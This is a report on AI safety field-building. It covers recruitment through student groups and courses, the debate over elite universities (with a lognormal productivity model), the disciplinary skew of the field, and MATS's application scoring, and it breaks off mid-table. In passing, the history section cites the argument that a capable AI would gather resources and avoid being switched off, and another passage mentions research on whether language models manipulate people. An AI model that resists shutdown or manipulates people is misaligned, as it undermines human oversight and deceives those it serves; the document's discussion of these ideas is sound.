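Many of these people might have entered the field anyway. BlueDot tried to measure this for its online course, which teaches material similar to that of the student groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 people from the 2022 course, or 37 percent of the cohort, now work more or less full-time on AI safety, including 18 who did so before it began. BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the rest, about 6 percent of everyone who took the course, would not be in the field without it. It believes it helped the other 85 find better opportunities or do better work. If the same proportion held at Georgia Tech, a very good year would have brought in about three people who would otherwise have done something else.

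The true number could be higher, since student groups often reach people who have never heard of AI safety. Kairos used an AI agent and manual checks to find about 80 people who had taken part in its programmes and now work full-time at core AI safety organisations. Many had no other contact with the field's programmes, so Kairos credits itself with a large share of these careers. But SPAR, which Kairos runs, now takes more than 500 people a round, so 80 must be a small minority of all participants, even allowing for those who have only just finished.

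People already in the field give student groups more credit in surveys. Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which a university group was the most common influence on respondents' careers. In an earlier Open Philanthropy survey, people divided the credit for their careers among all their influences connected with effective altruism. They gave 6 to 7 percent to effective altruism groups, including 4 to 5 percent to student groups. The two results are compatible if many people remember a student group as one influence among several. Neither survey included students who attended a group and then went into unrelated work such as banking.

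School programmes have an even shorter record. Non-Trivial and Leaf have traced more than 500 recent alumni and found over 40 who are staff, organisers or fellows at an effective altruism or AI safety organisation. This group, about 8 percent of the total, includes people who run university effective altruism groups or work on unrelated causes, so the share in AI safety must be lower. Many alumni, however, are still too young for a job. More than half of those who reported where they studied were at an Ivy League university or one of the world's top ten. Pupils who score so well on puzzles would probably have done well without a five-week course, and the same applies to the many SPARC and ESPR alumni who went on to MIT, Stanford or Oxford.

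Whether new recruits can contribute in time depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Kairos once worried that money spent on beginners would be wasted if that happened within a few years, because it expected even the best to need one to three years before they did useful work. It now estimates five to nine months and has decided to expand its support for university groups. But this estimate covers only the most promising participants, roughly the top 30 percent in Pathfinder and the top 10 percent in SPAR. Kairos attributes the faster progress mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some students to leave university early.

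Organisers who work with ordinary beginners expect them to need longer before they can get a job. Yixiong and Parv thought in 2025 that a good first-year student would need at least two years to become employable in industry, and decided to put more effort into graduate students, most of whom only need to change their topic. An organiser at the University of Chicago estimated three years or more between a beginner's first project and a job at a good safety organisation. The organiser still defended teaching beginners, arguing that university groups can achieve little if AI becomes dangerous very soon, so they may as well plan for a future in which their members have five years or more.

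That argument is weaker for school pupils, who are more years away from doing research. A 16-year-old who attended Atlas in 2022 is about 20 now, and the median MATS fellow is 27.

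## The case for recruiting at elite universities

Field-builders are looking for founders of new AI safety groups mostly at selective universities. The reasoning behind this preference comes from effective altruism and has four premises. Research output is heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of people produces a large share of it. Recruiters can partly identify the most productive people in advance. Those people make up a larger share of students at selective universities than elsewhere. Recruiters have little time, so they should spend it where they are most likely to meet such people.

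All four premises could be true and still justify only a mild preference for elite universities, so much of the dispute is about numbers.

### Who made the argument

Much of the evidence comes from *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review that Daniel and Todd published in March 2021. They distinguished past performance, which includes luck, from the performance that a recruiter could have predicted. They found that the top 1 percent of people accounted for 4 percent to more than 80 percent of total past performance in fields such as science, start-ups and publishing, compared with 3 to 3.7 percent among cooks and mail carriers.

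Daniel and Todd had less evidence on prediction. The clearest case was science, where past citations predict later citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Most undergraduates have no citations, so only the Olympiad result helps a campus recruiter much. The review, which they described as shallow, left them a little less confident that very large, predictable differences are widespread, though they still thought it often reasonable to act as if they were.

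Todd then gave practical advice in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He recommended that employers invest a great deal in advertising and selection where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's local groups, applied similar reasoning to campuses. Its Campus Specialist programme offered full-time salaries to people who would build up groups at a short list of top universities. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, told CEA that top universities may be "the single best overall situation" for recruitment, because so many gifted people spend years there at an age when they are choosing values and careers. CEA estimated that ten committed graduates would be worth about $80 million, before allowing for those who would have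 found the movement anyway. One of its staff said CEA would probably fund a single campus at $3 million a year if an organiser had a good use for the money.

CEA ended the programme in 2022 and, according to *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, sent organisers to Open Philanthropy for funding instead. Two years later, CEA began giving extra support to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and eight American universities.

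In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, Bergal and Zabel (2021) similarly invited proposals for programmes aimed at "particularly promising" people aged 15 to 25, and suggested selecting them by Olympiad participation, high test scores and competitive awards. All these programmes were for effective altruism or work on the long-term future, and AI safety groups inherited both the approach and Open Philanthropy's funding.

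Critics within effective altruism have objected to the focus on elite universities for years. Lemien (2022), in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, questioned why support for student groups seemed to go mainly to highly ranked institutions. Pinsent (2023), in *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, objected more sharply, asking why anyone would filter for the top 1 percent of people when they could have the top 10 percent.

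### What heavy tails imply for selection

A simple model gives an answer to Pinsent. Suppose that the logarithm of people's output follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Output itself is then lognormal, the pattern that results when many independent factors (skill, effort, choice of problem) multiply together. To find how much of the total comes from the top fraction p of people, weight each person by their output. This moves the bell curve up by σ standard deviations, so the share above the cut-off is

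share = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off in standard deviations (2.33 for the top 1 percent and 1.28 for the top 10 percent). With σ = 1, the top 1 percent produce about 9 percent of the total and the top 10 percent produce about 39 percent.

Recruiters cannot see future output. They see a signal, such as a test score or the name of a university. If the signal has a correlation of ρ with log output, weighting people by output moves the signal's bell curve up by only ρσ. People in the top fraction p on the signal therefore produce, as a multiple of the average,

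advantage = Φ(ρσ − z) / p

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the top 1 percent on the signal are 3.4 times as productive as the average person. If the signal predicted productivity perfectly, the top 1 percent would be 9.2 times as productive.

| Spread of log output (σ) | Share produced by top 1% | Share produced by top 10% | Productivity of the top 1% on a signal with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 1.9 times average |
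| 1 | 9% | 39% | 3.4 times average |
| 1.28 | 15% | 50% | 4.6 times average |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 9.2 times average |

By the same formula, with σ = 1, the top 10 percent on the signal are 2.2 times as productive as average, so the top 1 percent are about 1.6 times as productive as the top 10 percent. An employer who can fill only one post should still prefer someone from the top 1 percent. But if the same budget can pay for either one person from the top 1 percent or two from the top 10 percent, the two will produce more. If the signal predicted productivity perfectly, the ratio would be 2.4 and the single hire would produce more. Uncertainty therefore weakens the case for extreme selectivity, but there is still good reason to be selective.

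The advice from 80,000 Hours depends on output having quite a heavy tail. 80,000 Hours suggested that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. With σ = 1, expected output is 1.6 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 80th, and 2.2 times as high at the 95th, even if people know their percentile exactly.

A distribution can be called heavy-tailed even when its top performers produce a small share of the total. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people?* simulated several lognormal distributions, and in one with σ of about 0.3 the top 1 percent produced only 2.2 percent of the total. Multiplying two factors that each vary as much as IQ scores gave the top 1 percent a 1.6 percent share. "Intelligence times effort", a common explanation of exceptional output, therefore concentrates output very little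 unless the factors vary much more than IQ scores do or there are many more of them.

Science seems to have a heavier tail than that. *The European research elite* (2025) found that the most productive tenth of academics in 11 countries account for about half of all output, which corresponds to σ = 1.28 in the table. Nobody appears to have measured the distribution for AI safety research, and it may differ between kinds of work. The philosopher Richard Chappell, replying to Pinsent, thought that quality matters far more than quantity where progress needs rare insights, and less where ordinary research can gradually solve a problem. Some empirical AI safety work, such as running a known evaluation on a new model, is closer to the second kind.

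### Talent or position

Papers and citations are an imperfect measure of how much people differ. Several of Daniel and Todd's readers pointed out that researchers mostly cite the best-known paper, even when the next one is nearly as good. One reader asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for the leading scientist's work if that scientist gets 1,000 more citations than the runner-up. The runner-up's work might be almost as useful.

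Sociologists of science have two main explanations for lasting differences in scientists' output. The "sacred spark" explanation is that some people have a stable drive or ability that others lack. The cumulative advantage explanation is that early success brings money, assistants and reputation, which bring more success. The first explanation is a reason to search hard for exceptional people. If the second is right, a field could create more productive researchers by giving more people good positions.

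Evidence from long careers fits both explanations. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,000 late-career scientists and found that they had settled early into high or low productivity classes and mostly stayed there. *The European research elite* gives more support to the spark explanation, since institutional factors predicted little and the top performers worked longer hours and cared more about research. But a successful researcher has more reason to work long hours and more freedom to avoid teaching, so some of these traits could result from success.

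People who change jobs provide a better test. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that matched 778 mid-career researchers in pairs, with one moving to a place with more funded doctoral students and postdocs and the other to a place with fewer. Using these pairs and productivity data on 78,000 faculty in 25 disciplines, they concluded that elite institutions publish more because they have more funded students and postdocs, not because their professors are more talented.

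Two other datasets also suggest that differences in research output depend more on the positions people hold than on where they trained. Foreign-trained professors in the United States publish 0.09 more papers a year in the most-cited 1 percent than US-trained professors do. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that 96 percent of this gap disappeared in comparisons between people of the same rank in the same institution, field and year. In computer science, graduates of elite departments started their faculty careers with higher output, but *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) concluded that productivity is associated with the department where people currently work, not where they trained.

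This evidence suggests that measured output exaggerates differences in talent, so a σ of 1.28 for papers is probably too high for what a recruiter is trying to find. A programme that gives the best mentors and the most computing power to the recruits it considers most promising will later find that they did best, whether or not it chose well. But the evidence doesn't show that talent is evenly spread. Departments choose whom to hire, so professors of the same rank in the same department are likely to be similar in ability, and comparing only them hides differences that existed before they were hired. They had also all won academic posts, which most undergraduates never do.

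### Density and coverage

Even if exceptional students are much more common at elite universities, most of them may study elsewhere. Suppose that there are a million students, 10,000 of them exceptional, and that elite universities have 1 percent of all students and 10 percent of the exceptional ones. Exceptional students would then be 11 times as common at elite universities, making up one in ten students there (1,000 of 10,000) and one in 110 at other universities (9,000 of 990,000).

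A recruiter who has time to meet 500 randomly chosen students would find 50 exceptional ones at the elite universities and four or five at the others. The other universities would yield more exceptional students for the same money if the recruiter could assess students there for less than one-eleventh of the cost per student. Recruiters who have already met all 10,000 students at the elite universities also have to look elsewhere.

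The two sides in this dispute often make compatible claims. One of CEA's critics noted that about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people whose first degree was from outside the world's top 100 universities. A defender replied that two-thirds had therefore come from 100 of the world's roughly 30,000 universities. Laureates can be concentrated at top universities even though a search limited to those universities would miss many of them.

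*Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, a forum post, uses scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, to argue for recruiting at more universities. The median student at Harvard or Princeton scored 1510, and at about 50 colleges at least a quarter of students scored that high. Harvard has about 7,000 undergraduates, so about 3,500 are above its median. A university with 14,000 undergraduates, a quarter of whom reach the same score, has the same number. The University of Texas at Austin has 41,000 undergraduates and Michigan has 33,000.

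But the SAT has a maximum of 1600, so it cannot distinguish very good students from extraordinary ones. One commenter on the post knew about 40 people who had attended Olympiad training camps or reached the finals of research contests, and all but one or two had gone to top-ten universities. The sample is one person's acquaintances, but it would make sense for students to be more concentrated at top universities as the standard rises.

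Prizes give a rough check on this. Commenters looked up the first degrees of 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Six had gone to a top-ten American university, 16 to another American university, three to Oxford or Cambridge and seven to universities elsewhere. If the top ten taught about 1 percent of American undergraduates, future winners were about 37 times as common there as at other American universities. Still, nearly three-quarters of the American-educated winners had studied outside the top ten. Six people are too few for a precise ratio, and some of the six may owe part of their success to contacts they made at university.

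Only one of the 22 Fields medallists since 2002 did a first degree in the United States, at Harvard, so a search limited to undergraduates at American universities would have missed the other 21. Countries also differ in how concentrated their students are. Several commenters observed that Germany has no real equivalent of Harvard, so a recruiter there cannot find most of the strongest students on a few campuses.

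For policy work, coverage may matter even more. Two well-known studies, by Jonathan Wai and colleagues and by Raj Chetty's team, report that graduates of a few elite universities hold a disproportionate share of powerful positions in America. Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America’s Leaders* reports in response that graduates of the states' leading public universities outnumber elite-university graduates in many such positions, especially in state government. A group that wants to influence AI legislation in Texas therefore has good reason to recruit at the University of Texas at Austin.

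Recruiters don't meet students at random, which reduces the advantage of elite universities. An organiser at a large public university can advertise in advanced classes, as the Harvard and MIT groups did. Many such universities also have honours colleges for their strongest students. According to one of CEA's commenters, Penn State's honours college has about half as many undergraduates as Princeton, with similar SAT scores. Within groups like these, the difference in density could be quite small.

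CEA's staff accept much of this. The head of its university team wrote in 2024 that most of the talented people it would want are not at "these few institutions". The team was spending about 20 percent of its time on the ten chosen universities and at least 30 percent on broad support, which reached 189 organisers in 34 countries that year. That division seems sensible if it matters both to recruit where talented people are concentrated and to reach those who are elsewhere.

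### What a prestigious degree signals

The best evidence on how selectors use a university's name comes from economics. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,320 applications to one top doctoral programme between 2013 and 2019. It tracked where the applicants went on to study and, for the earlier years, which became assistant professors. "Ivy Plus" graduates, from the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke or Chicago, were twice as likely as others to enter a top-ten programme. The degree had a larger effect than test scores or referees' opinions.

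Bai and colleagues found that the Ivy Plus students whom admissions committees accepted were much more likely than their classmates to become assistant professors in top-ten departments. If committees were overrating famous names, these students should have done worse than their classmates on the job market. Bai and colleagues therefore could not reject the view that committees use the information they have efficiently and fairly. Ivy Plus students have already passed a demanding selection, and relying on that selection takes fewer resources than repeating it.

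The test is weaker than it looks because its outcome is another committee decision. Bai and colleagues assume that doctoral programmes and the departments that hire their graduates judge quality in the same way. If both overrate the same universities, Ivy Plus graduates will succeed at each stage whether or not they do better research. A more independent test would compare the quality of later work by Ivy Plus graduates and others, ideally as judged by people who do not know where each researcher studied.

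A strong student at a less selective university can also lose out because of their classmates. Selectors who cannot assess everyone in detail judge people partly by their group's average, and Bai and colleagues note that students may benefit from being pooled with highly skilled classmates. References can also put the student at a disadvantage. Professors who wrote several letters in the sample had more influence on admissions. Committees had good reason to trust them, because they were more productive researchers and gave more informative ratings. But there are few such professors, and a student who has never met one cannot get a letter from them.

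A degree deserves less weight when the selector knows more about the applicant. An organiser deciding which campus to visit has no information about individual students, so the university's average is a useful guide. A mentor who has read an applicant's code and supervised a project has much better evidence, and the university's name should add little. One commenter on *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* guessed that hiring only from the top 25 or 50 universities would remove perhaps the worst tenth of candidates, along with many of the best. The case for elite universities is therefore stronger for deciding where to advertise than for deciding whom to hire.

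### Similar minds, family money and open applications

Recruiting at a few universities can make them look like better places to recruit. CEA cited a survey of 217 people whom Open Philanthropy expected to do especially valuable work. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that the analysis attributed to local groups. But the movement had done more outreach at such universities than at others, so it would have found many of its people there even if students elsewhere were equally promising. The same problem affects the EA Survey's figures on where respondents studied.

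Nobody seems to have run a fair comparison, which would give groups at less selective universities similar money and staff and track what became of their members. The closest evidence comes from Georgia Tech, a public university outside CEA's ten, whose group placed more than 15 members in fellowships or jobs in one year. CEA's target for each of its ten groups is eight highly engaged new people a year. The two measures differ, and Georgia Tech is itself selective and strong in computing, but the result suggests that ten universities are too few.

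Which university someone attends also depends on what their family can afford. A commenter compared Rice, a private university in Houston, with the University of Texas at Austin, which ranks lower but costs a Texan about $40,000 less. Many bright students will choose Austin for that reason. Others noted that wealthier applicants can more easily afford the hobbies and volunteering that elite colleges reward. Recruiters therefore have reason to consider background as well as achievement. One of Pinsent's commenters argued that someone from a poor family who reached Oxford is probably more able than richer classmates with the same record.

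*On Elitism in EA* adds that students with $50,000 of debt cannot easily give several hours a week to preventing a distant risk, and that an elitist reputation may discourage people who would otherwise have helped. It also objects to recruiting so many people from the same 10 to 20 universities, since they may think alike and make the same mistakes. A commenter on Pinsent's post worried more about motives, because elite colleges select people who are good at winning competitions for status, and such people may be tempted to treat developing advanced AI as another race to win. No one offered data for this, and students who wanted only status would have easier ways to get it than joining an AI safety club.

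Defenders reply that recruitment is not meant to benefit the recruits. *EA is elitist. Should it stay that way?* argues that effective altruists prioritize some charities because they do far more good than others, and should choose where to do outreach in the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks each university deserves an equal share of the money. It is less convincing against the objections about cost and similarity, because a filter that excludes able poor people, or selects people with the same blind spots, makes the research worse.

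The other reply is that the field is much more open than its critics suggest. Even in 2021, Bergal and Zabel encouraged programmes for people far from the movement's centres, such as an online AI safety course and free books. They also wanted native speakers to produce more material in languages other than English. Groups at any university can now apply for funding throughout the year, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. BlueDot and Leaf teach online, so their students can live anywhere.

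Online courses weaken the case for concentrating on a few campuses. Density matters because meeting students takes time, but a course that costs little to advertise can reach the other 90 percent and select students by a test or a piece of work. This selection may still favour the same people, as the large share of Non-Trivial and Leaf alumni at elite universities suggests. Either the puzzles pick out much the same students as elite admissions offices do, or the teenagers who hear about these programmes were already likely to attend those universities.

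Access to references is harder to widen, since it depends on having met the right people. SPAR's remote projects help, but students at universities without an AI safety group are less likely to hear about them.

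## Why mathematics, physics, computer science and philosophy dominate

AI safety researchers come from a narrow range of subjects as well as from selective universities. Philosophers and mathematicians started the field, computer scientists now do most of the technical work, and many physicists have joined them. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and biologists seem much rarer.

### What the figures cover

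No one appears to have counted AI safety researchers by degree subject. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers five rounds of applications but gives only the level of applicants' degrees. ERA publishes short biographies of its fellows, as in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, but does not count their degree subjects.

Nonlinear, an effective altruism organisation, interviewed eleven safety researchers in about 2022. All eleven had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Nonlinear warned that they were not a random sample, and even a random sample of eleven could miss a sizeable minority. If 23 percent of the field had not studied such a subject, the chance of picking eleven people who all had would still be about 6 percent, or (1 − 0.23)^11.

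The training programmes' published lists of subjects at least show that there are exceptions. MATS mentions policy research and security studies alongside mathematics and physics as common backgrounds of successful fellows. In summer 2026, ARENA could draw on expertise in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and 12 of its 26 participants had or were working on a doctorate.

The best reason to believe in the skew toward these subjects is that most technical researchers run experiments on machine-learning models. Much less is known about the non-technical staff, who make up 500 of the 1,100 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

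### How each discipline came in

Philosophers posed the original problem of AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history based on 323 dated events, begins with the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom and others argued that a very capable system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach whatever goal it had. No such system existed to experiment on, so they had to rely on reasoning alone. Three of Nonlinear's eleven researchers named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a major influence on their choice of career. One of them, Stephen Casper, gave up biology and bioinformatics for statistics and machine learning after reading it.

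Mathematicians tried to make the problem precise. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley turned from public outreach to formal work on idealised agents. One of its topics was logical induction, which concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory is little help because it assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is not true of a program that reasons about its own code.

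Computer scientists became dominant once there were language models to study. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the change to 2020 and 2021. Work on foundations and strategy accounts for 67 percent of its events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6 percent from 2024 to mid-2026, when technical safety accounts for about 60 percent. The size of the drop is unreliable, because the first period contains only nine events and the author recorded recent years in far more detail. The history's count of interpretability papers, which rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, is better evidence of where the field has grown. Among the older institutions, the Oxford institute closed in April 2024, and MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy the same year.

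Physicists brought a habit of looking for a few quantities that describe a whole system when it has too many parts to follow one by one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins, showed with colleagues at OpenAI that a language model's prediction error falls along a simple power law as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic.

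Another example borrows the term "free energy" from physics. For a model trained on n examples, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory gives approximately

F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the model's average error at its best fit and λ measures its complexity. Lower free energy is better, so extra complexity helps only if it reduces the error enough. In a simple statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be far smaller, because many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Some interpretability researchers estimate λ during training, since a sudden change may mark when a model acquires a new internal structure. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the smaller terms that this approximation leaves out, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship.

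PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. It has since set up a research division, described in its *Introducing PIRAMID*, that applies statistical physics to interpretability.

Physics also produces many more doctorates than there are permanent academic posts. Doctoral students and postdocs who hoped to leave academia made up a large part of ARENA's 2026 cohort, though ARENA doesn't say how many were physicists. The change of subject can be small for a physicist. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists an applied physics student from Harvard who models collective behaviour in ants, cells and centipedes and is interested in controlling groups of AI systems.

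### How the skew maintains itself

Newcomers hear early on that they need technical skills. Nonlinear's minimum requirements for technical safety research were being very comfortable with linear algebra, probability and calculus, being able to program, and having taken a machine learning course. People running experiments also had to be able to train and debug models. ARENA tests applicants' coding skills and advertises mainly through AI safety channels and the 80,000 Hours job board. A sociologist would probably not see these advertisements, and would need months of study before applying.

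Mentors then frame questions for the skills they have. One MATS research stream builds simplified mathematical models of how neural networks learn and, reasonably, asks for a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. Studying why people trust a model's explanations would need a mentor interested in that question, and MATS chooses mentors largely on the opinions of experts already in the field. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, when the programme expected to take 80. With so much competition, a mentor whose topic the experts don't recognise has little chance of being selected.

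Mentors also prefer applicants whose research resembles their own. In its summer 2026 round, MATS reduced applicants' scores for research skill by 15 percent if their experience was adjacent to the streams they had applied to, and by 40 percent if it was distant. Research skill was worth 50 of the 100 points for empirical applicants, so those with distant experience could earn at most 30 for it. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* concluded that these reductions were about right, because changing them hardly improved predictions of whom mentors would rank. But the analysis tested how well the scores matched mentors' preferences, not how well the fellows' research turned out, and it never tried a reduction of less than 30 percent for distant experience.

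In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS compared its cohort of about 60 with a field of roughly 500 technical researchers and warned that having too many mentors with one style of research might change the makeup of the field. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of that cohort's final presentations, and MATS planned to reduce that share.

People from other subjects can also find there is no job for them. Vael Gates, who had studied psychology and neuroscience, told Nonlinear that very few jobs combined AI safety with social science, so the only option was to "make up a job".

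### Attempts to bring in other disciplines

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made an early case for involving psychologists and other social scientists. It focused on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Debate works only if people are better at judging such arguments than at answering the question themselves, and that depends on human biases and reasoning. Irving and Askell proposed studying this with people as both the debaters and the judge, so that the experiments would not have to wait for better AI and the social scientists running them would not need to know machine learning.

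In 2022, PIBBSS paired researchers from other fields with alignment mentors for three months. Of its first 20 fellows, about five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Even a programme designed to widen the field drew nearly half its fellows from philosophy and physics. PIBBSS admitted it had done poorly at attracting people from legal and political theory, political economy and sociology.

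The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting research progress, and eight of the ten mentors they surveyed thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. But the fellows published little during the programme, partly because they were aiming for academic papers. Many also knew too little machine learning to turn an idea from a field such as evolutionary biology into something a researcher could try on a current model. PIBBSS decided to give more weight to earlier machine learning experience when choosing fellows for such projects.

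By 2024 more of the projects dealt with existing AI systems and more of the results were ready to publish. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands of "features" that ideally represent one concept each. He found that a small share of feature pairs occur together far more often than the rest, although interpretability researchers often assume that features occur independently. Aron Vallinder used the theory of cultural evolution to study whether cooperation based on reputation would emerge among language models, and a conference accepted a short version of the work. Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher.

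These are good results for a small programme, but they also show how outsiders tend to fit into the field. Clarke applied scientific training to a question interpretability researchers were already asking, while Vallinder brought a question from another discipline. After the 2024 round, PIBBSS said it wanted a better balance of research directions.

The PIBBSS programme is still small, with just over 73 alumni since 2022 (PIBBSS, 2026), while MATS takes about 120 fellows in one cohort. About 20 more PIBBSS fellows were due to start in Cape Town in November 2026, and the call for applications listed linguistics, media studies and the humanities as well as the sciences.

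Other recent efforts have produced few results so far. One of ERA's summer 2025 fellows, a doctoral student at Cambridge, studied whether language models manipulate people using theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks. MATS opened a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, but its first fellows finished only in early December. There seems to be nothing similar for law, where PIBBSS had trouble even finding candidates.

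### How much breadth the work needs

More than 55 percent of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey agreed that their field should be more multidisciplinary. They had expected less support for this from their colleagues. One complained that the field was full of computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" and asked for more behavioural science and game theory. Others suggested cognitive psychology, neuroscience, law, sociology and epistemology.

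Agreeing with such a statement commits respondents to nothing, and they offered few practical proposals. Some of their suggestions would not change the mix of disciplines much, since game theory and epistemology would mostly bring in more mathematicians, economists and philosophers. But men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in the sample, and women were more likely to want other disciplines and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a technical degree. A more balanced sample would probably have shown somewhat stronger support for including other disciplines.

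People who see alignment as mainly an engineering task can point to what the work involves. An AI company that wants its model to produce less harmful output must do this without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. In interviews for MATS's 2026 report on what employers need, hiring managers said this takes senior software engineers. PIBBSS's first cohort also supports this view, because good ideas were hard to use without some knowledge of machine learning.

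This argument is convincing about who should build and test safety measures, but it doesn't settle who should help decide what to test. Some safety questions are about people, such as whether they can judge a debate between AI systems or notice when a model is manipulating them, and a psychologist is more likely than an engineer to know which experiments have already failed. Small teams that include both wouldn't need to find one person with both kinds of training. Irving and Askell's experiments with human debaters are a good model, since the psychologists could start work without first learning to train a neural network.

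The lack of other backgrounds probably does the most harm in policy work. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulators can do. MATS held only a few interviews about governance, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is, but neither a machine learning degree nor a research fellowship in Berkeley teaches people how government works. The interviewees suggested placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, where they could learn from people who already do policy work.

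## How fellowships and employers select, and what degrees predict

MATS has no degree requirement. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, anyone who will be 18 by the start date can apply. Mentors look for signs that an applicant can do research, and a doctorate is one, alongside papers, test results and references.

MATS's summer 2026 round gives the best view of how selectors weigh these signs. It was the first round with central scoring; previously, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. MATS (2026) is an unsigned web report from May with 31 analyses of the results. It almost certainly comes from the programme's staff, since it mentions a colleague called Sanyu, and MATS's staff page lists someone of that name as running the application process. The report's notes mention an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI, so Claude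 may have written much of it. Several summaries also contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

### From 2,200 applications to 120 offers

About 2,200 people applied. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research or policy. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and gave advisory assessments of how well each of the others suited particular streams. Language models then graded the remaining applications against a rubric.

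About 600 people advanced to the mentors, according to the report's summary, but its tables list 791 for the empirical track alone, partly because MATS advanced some people with low scores. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after an interview or a work test. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted 63 people.

MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that when a stream ranked an applicant, the language model had recommended that applicant to the stream in 97.7 percent of cases. This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the model recommended applicants in 91 percent of all cases and so was unlikely to miss many. Streams ranked 3 percent of the applicants it recommended to them and 0.7 percent of those it advised against. Mentors never saw the applicants removed by the first screen, so nobody knows how many of them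 were good.

Language models are still weak judges of research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human judges. Checking whether a CV meets a minimum standard is easier, and the number of applications leaves few alternatives to using a model. An undergraduate research programme also had a model mark about 1,200 statements of purpose, but only after excluding applicants with a grade average below 3.2 (*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review*, 2026).

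For empirical applicants, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 · m · R + 0.35 · T + 0.15 · S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. The multiplier m discounts less relevant experience (0.85 if adjacent, 0.60 if distant, otherwise 1). Technical execution is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20).

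Take an invented physics doctoral student whose experience is adjacent to the streams she chooses. Out of 4, she gets 3 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.4, and her score is

0.50 × 0.85 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.4 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.57

Her score is slightly above the average of about 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the mentors. She would have scored 2.79 with directly relevant research and 2.19 with distant research. One more point for research would add 0.43 to her score, about four times as much as one more point for software engineering. The formula has no term for education, so her doctorate helps only if it raises one of the grades.

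### What the scores and tests predict

Judging the process requires two statistics. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Explained variance is the percentage by which a set of predictors reduces the average squared error, compared with guessing the average for everyone.

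The table covers the three cohorts before summer 2026, for which MATS has both application data and mentors' ratings of the fellows. The coding results come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and the explained variance from its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* The last column shows the calculated variance that features unrelated to the ratings would explain by chance.

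| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by application | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 9% |
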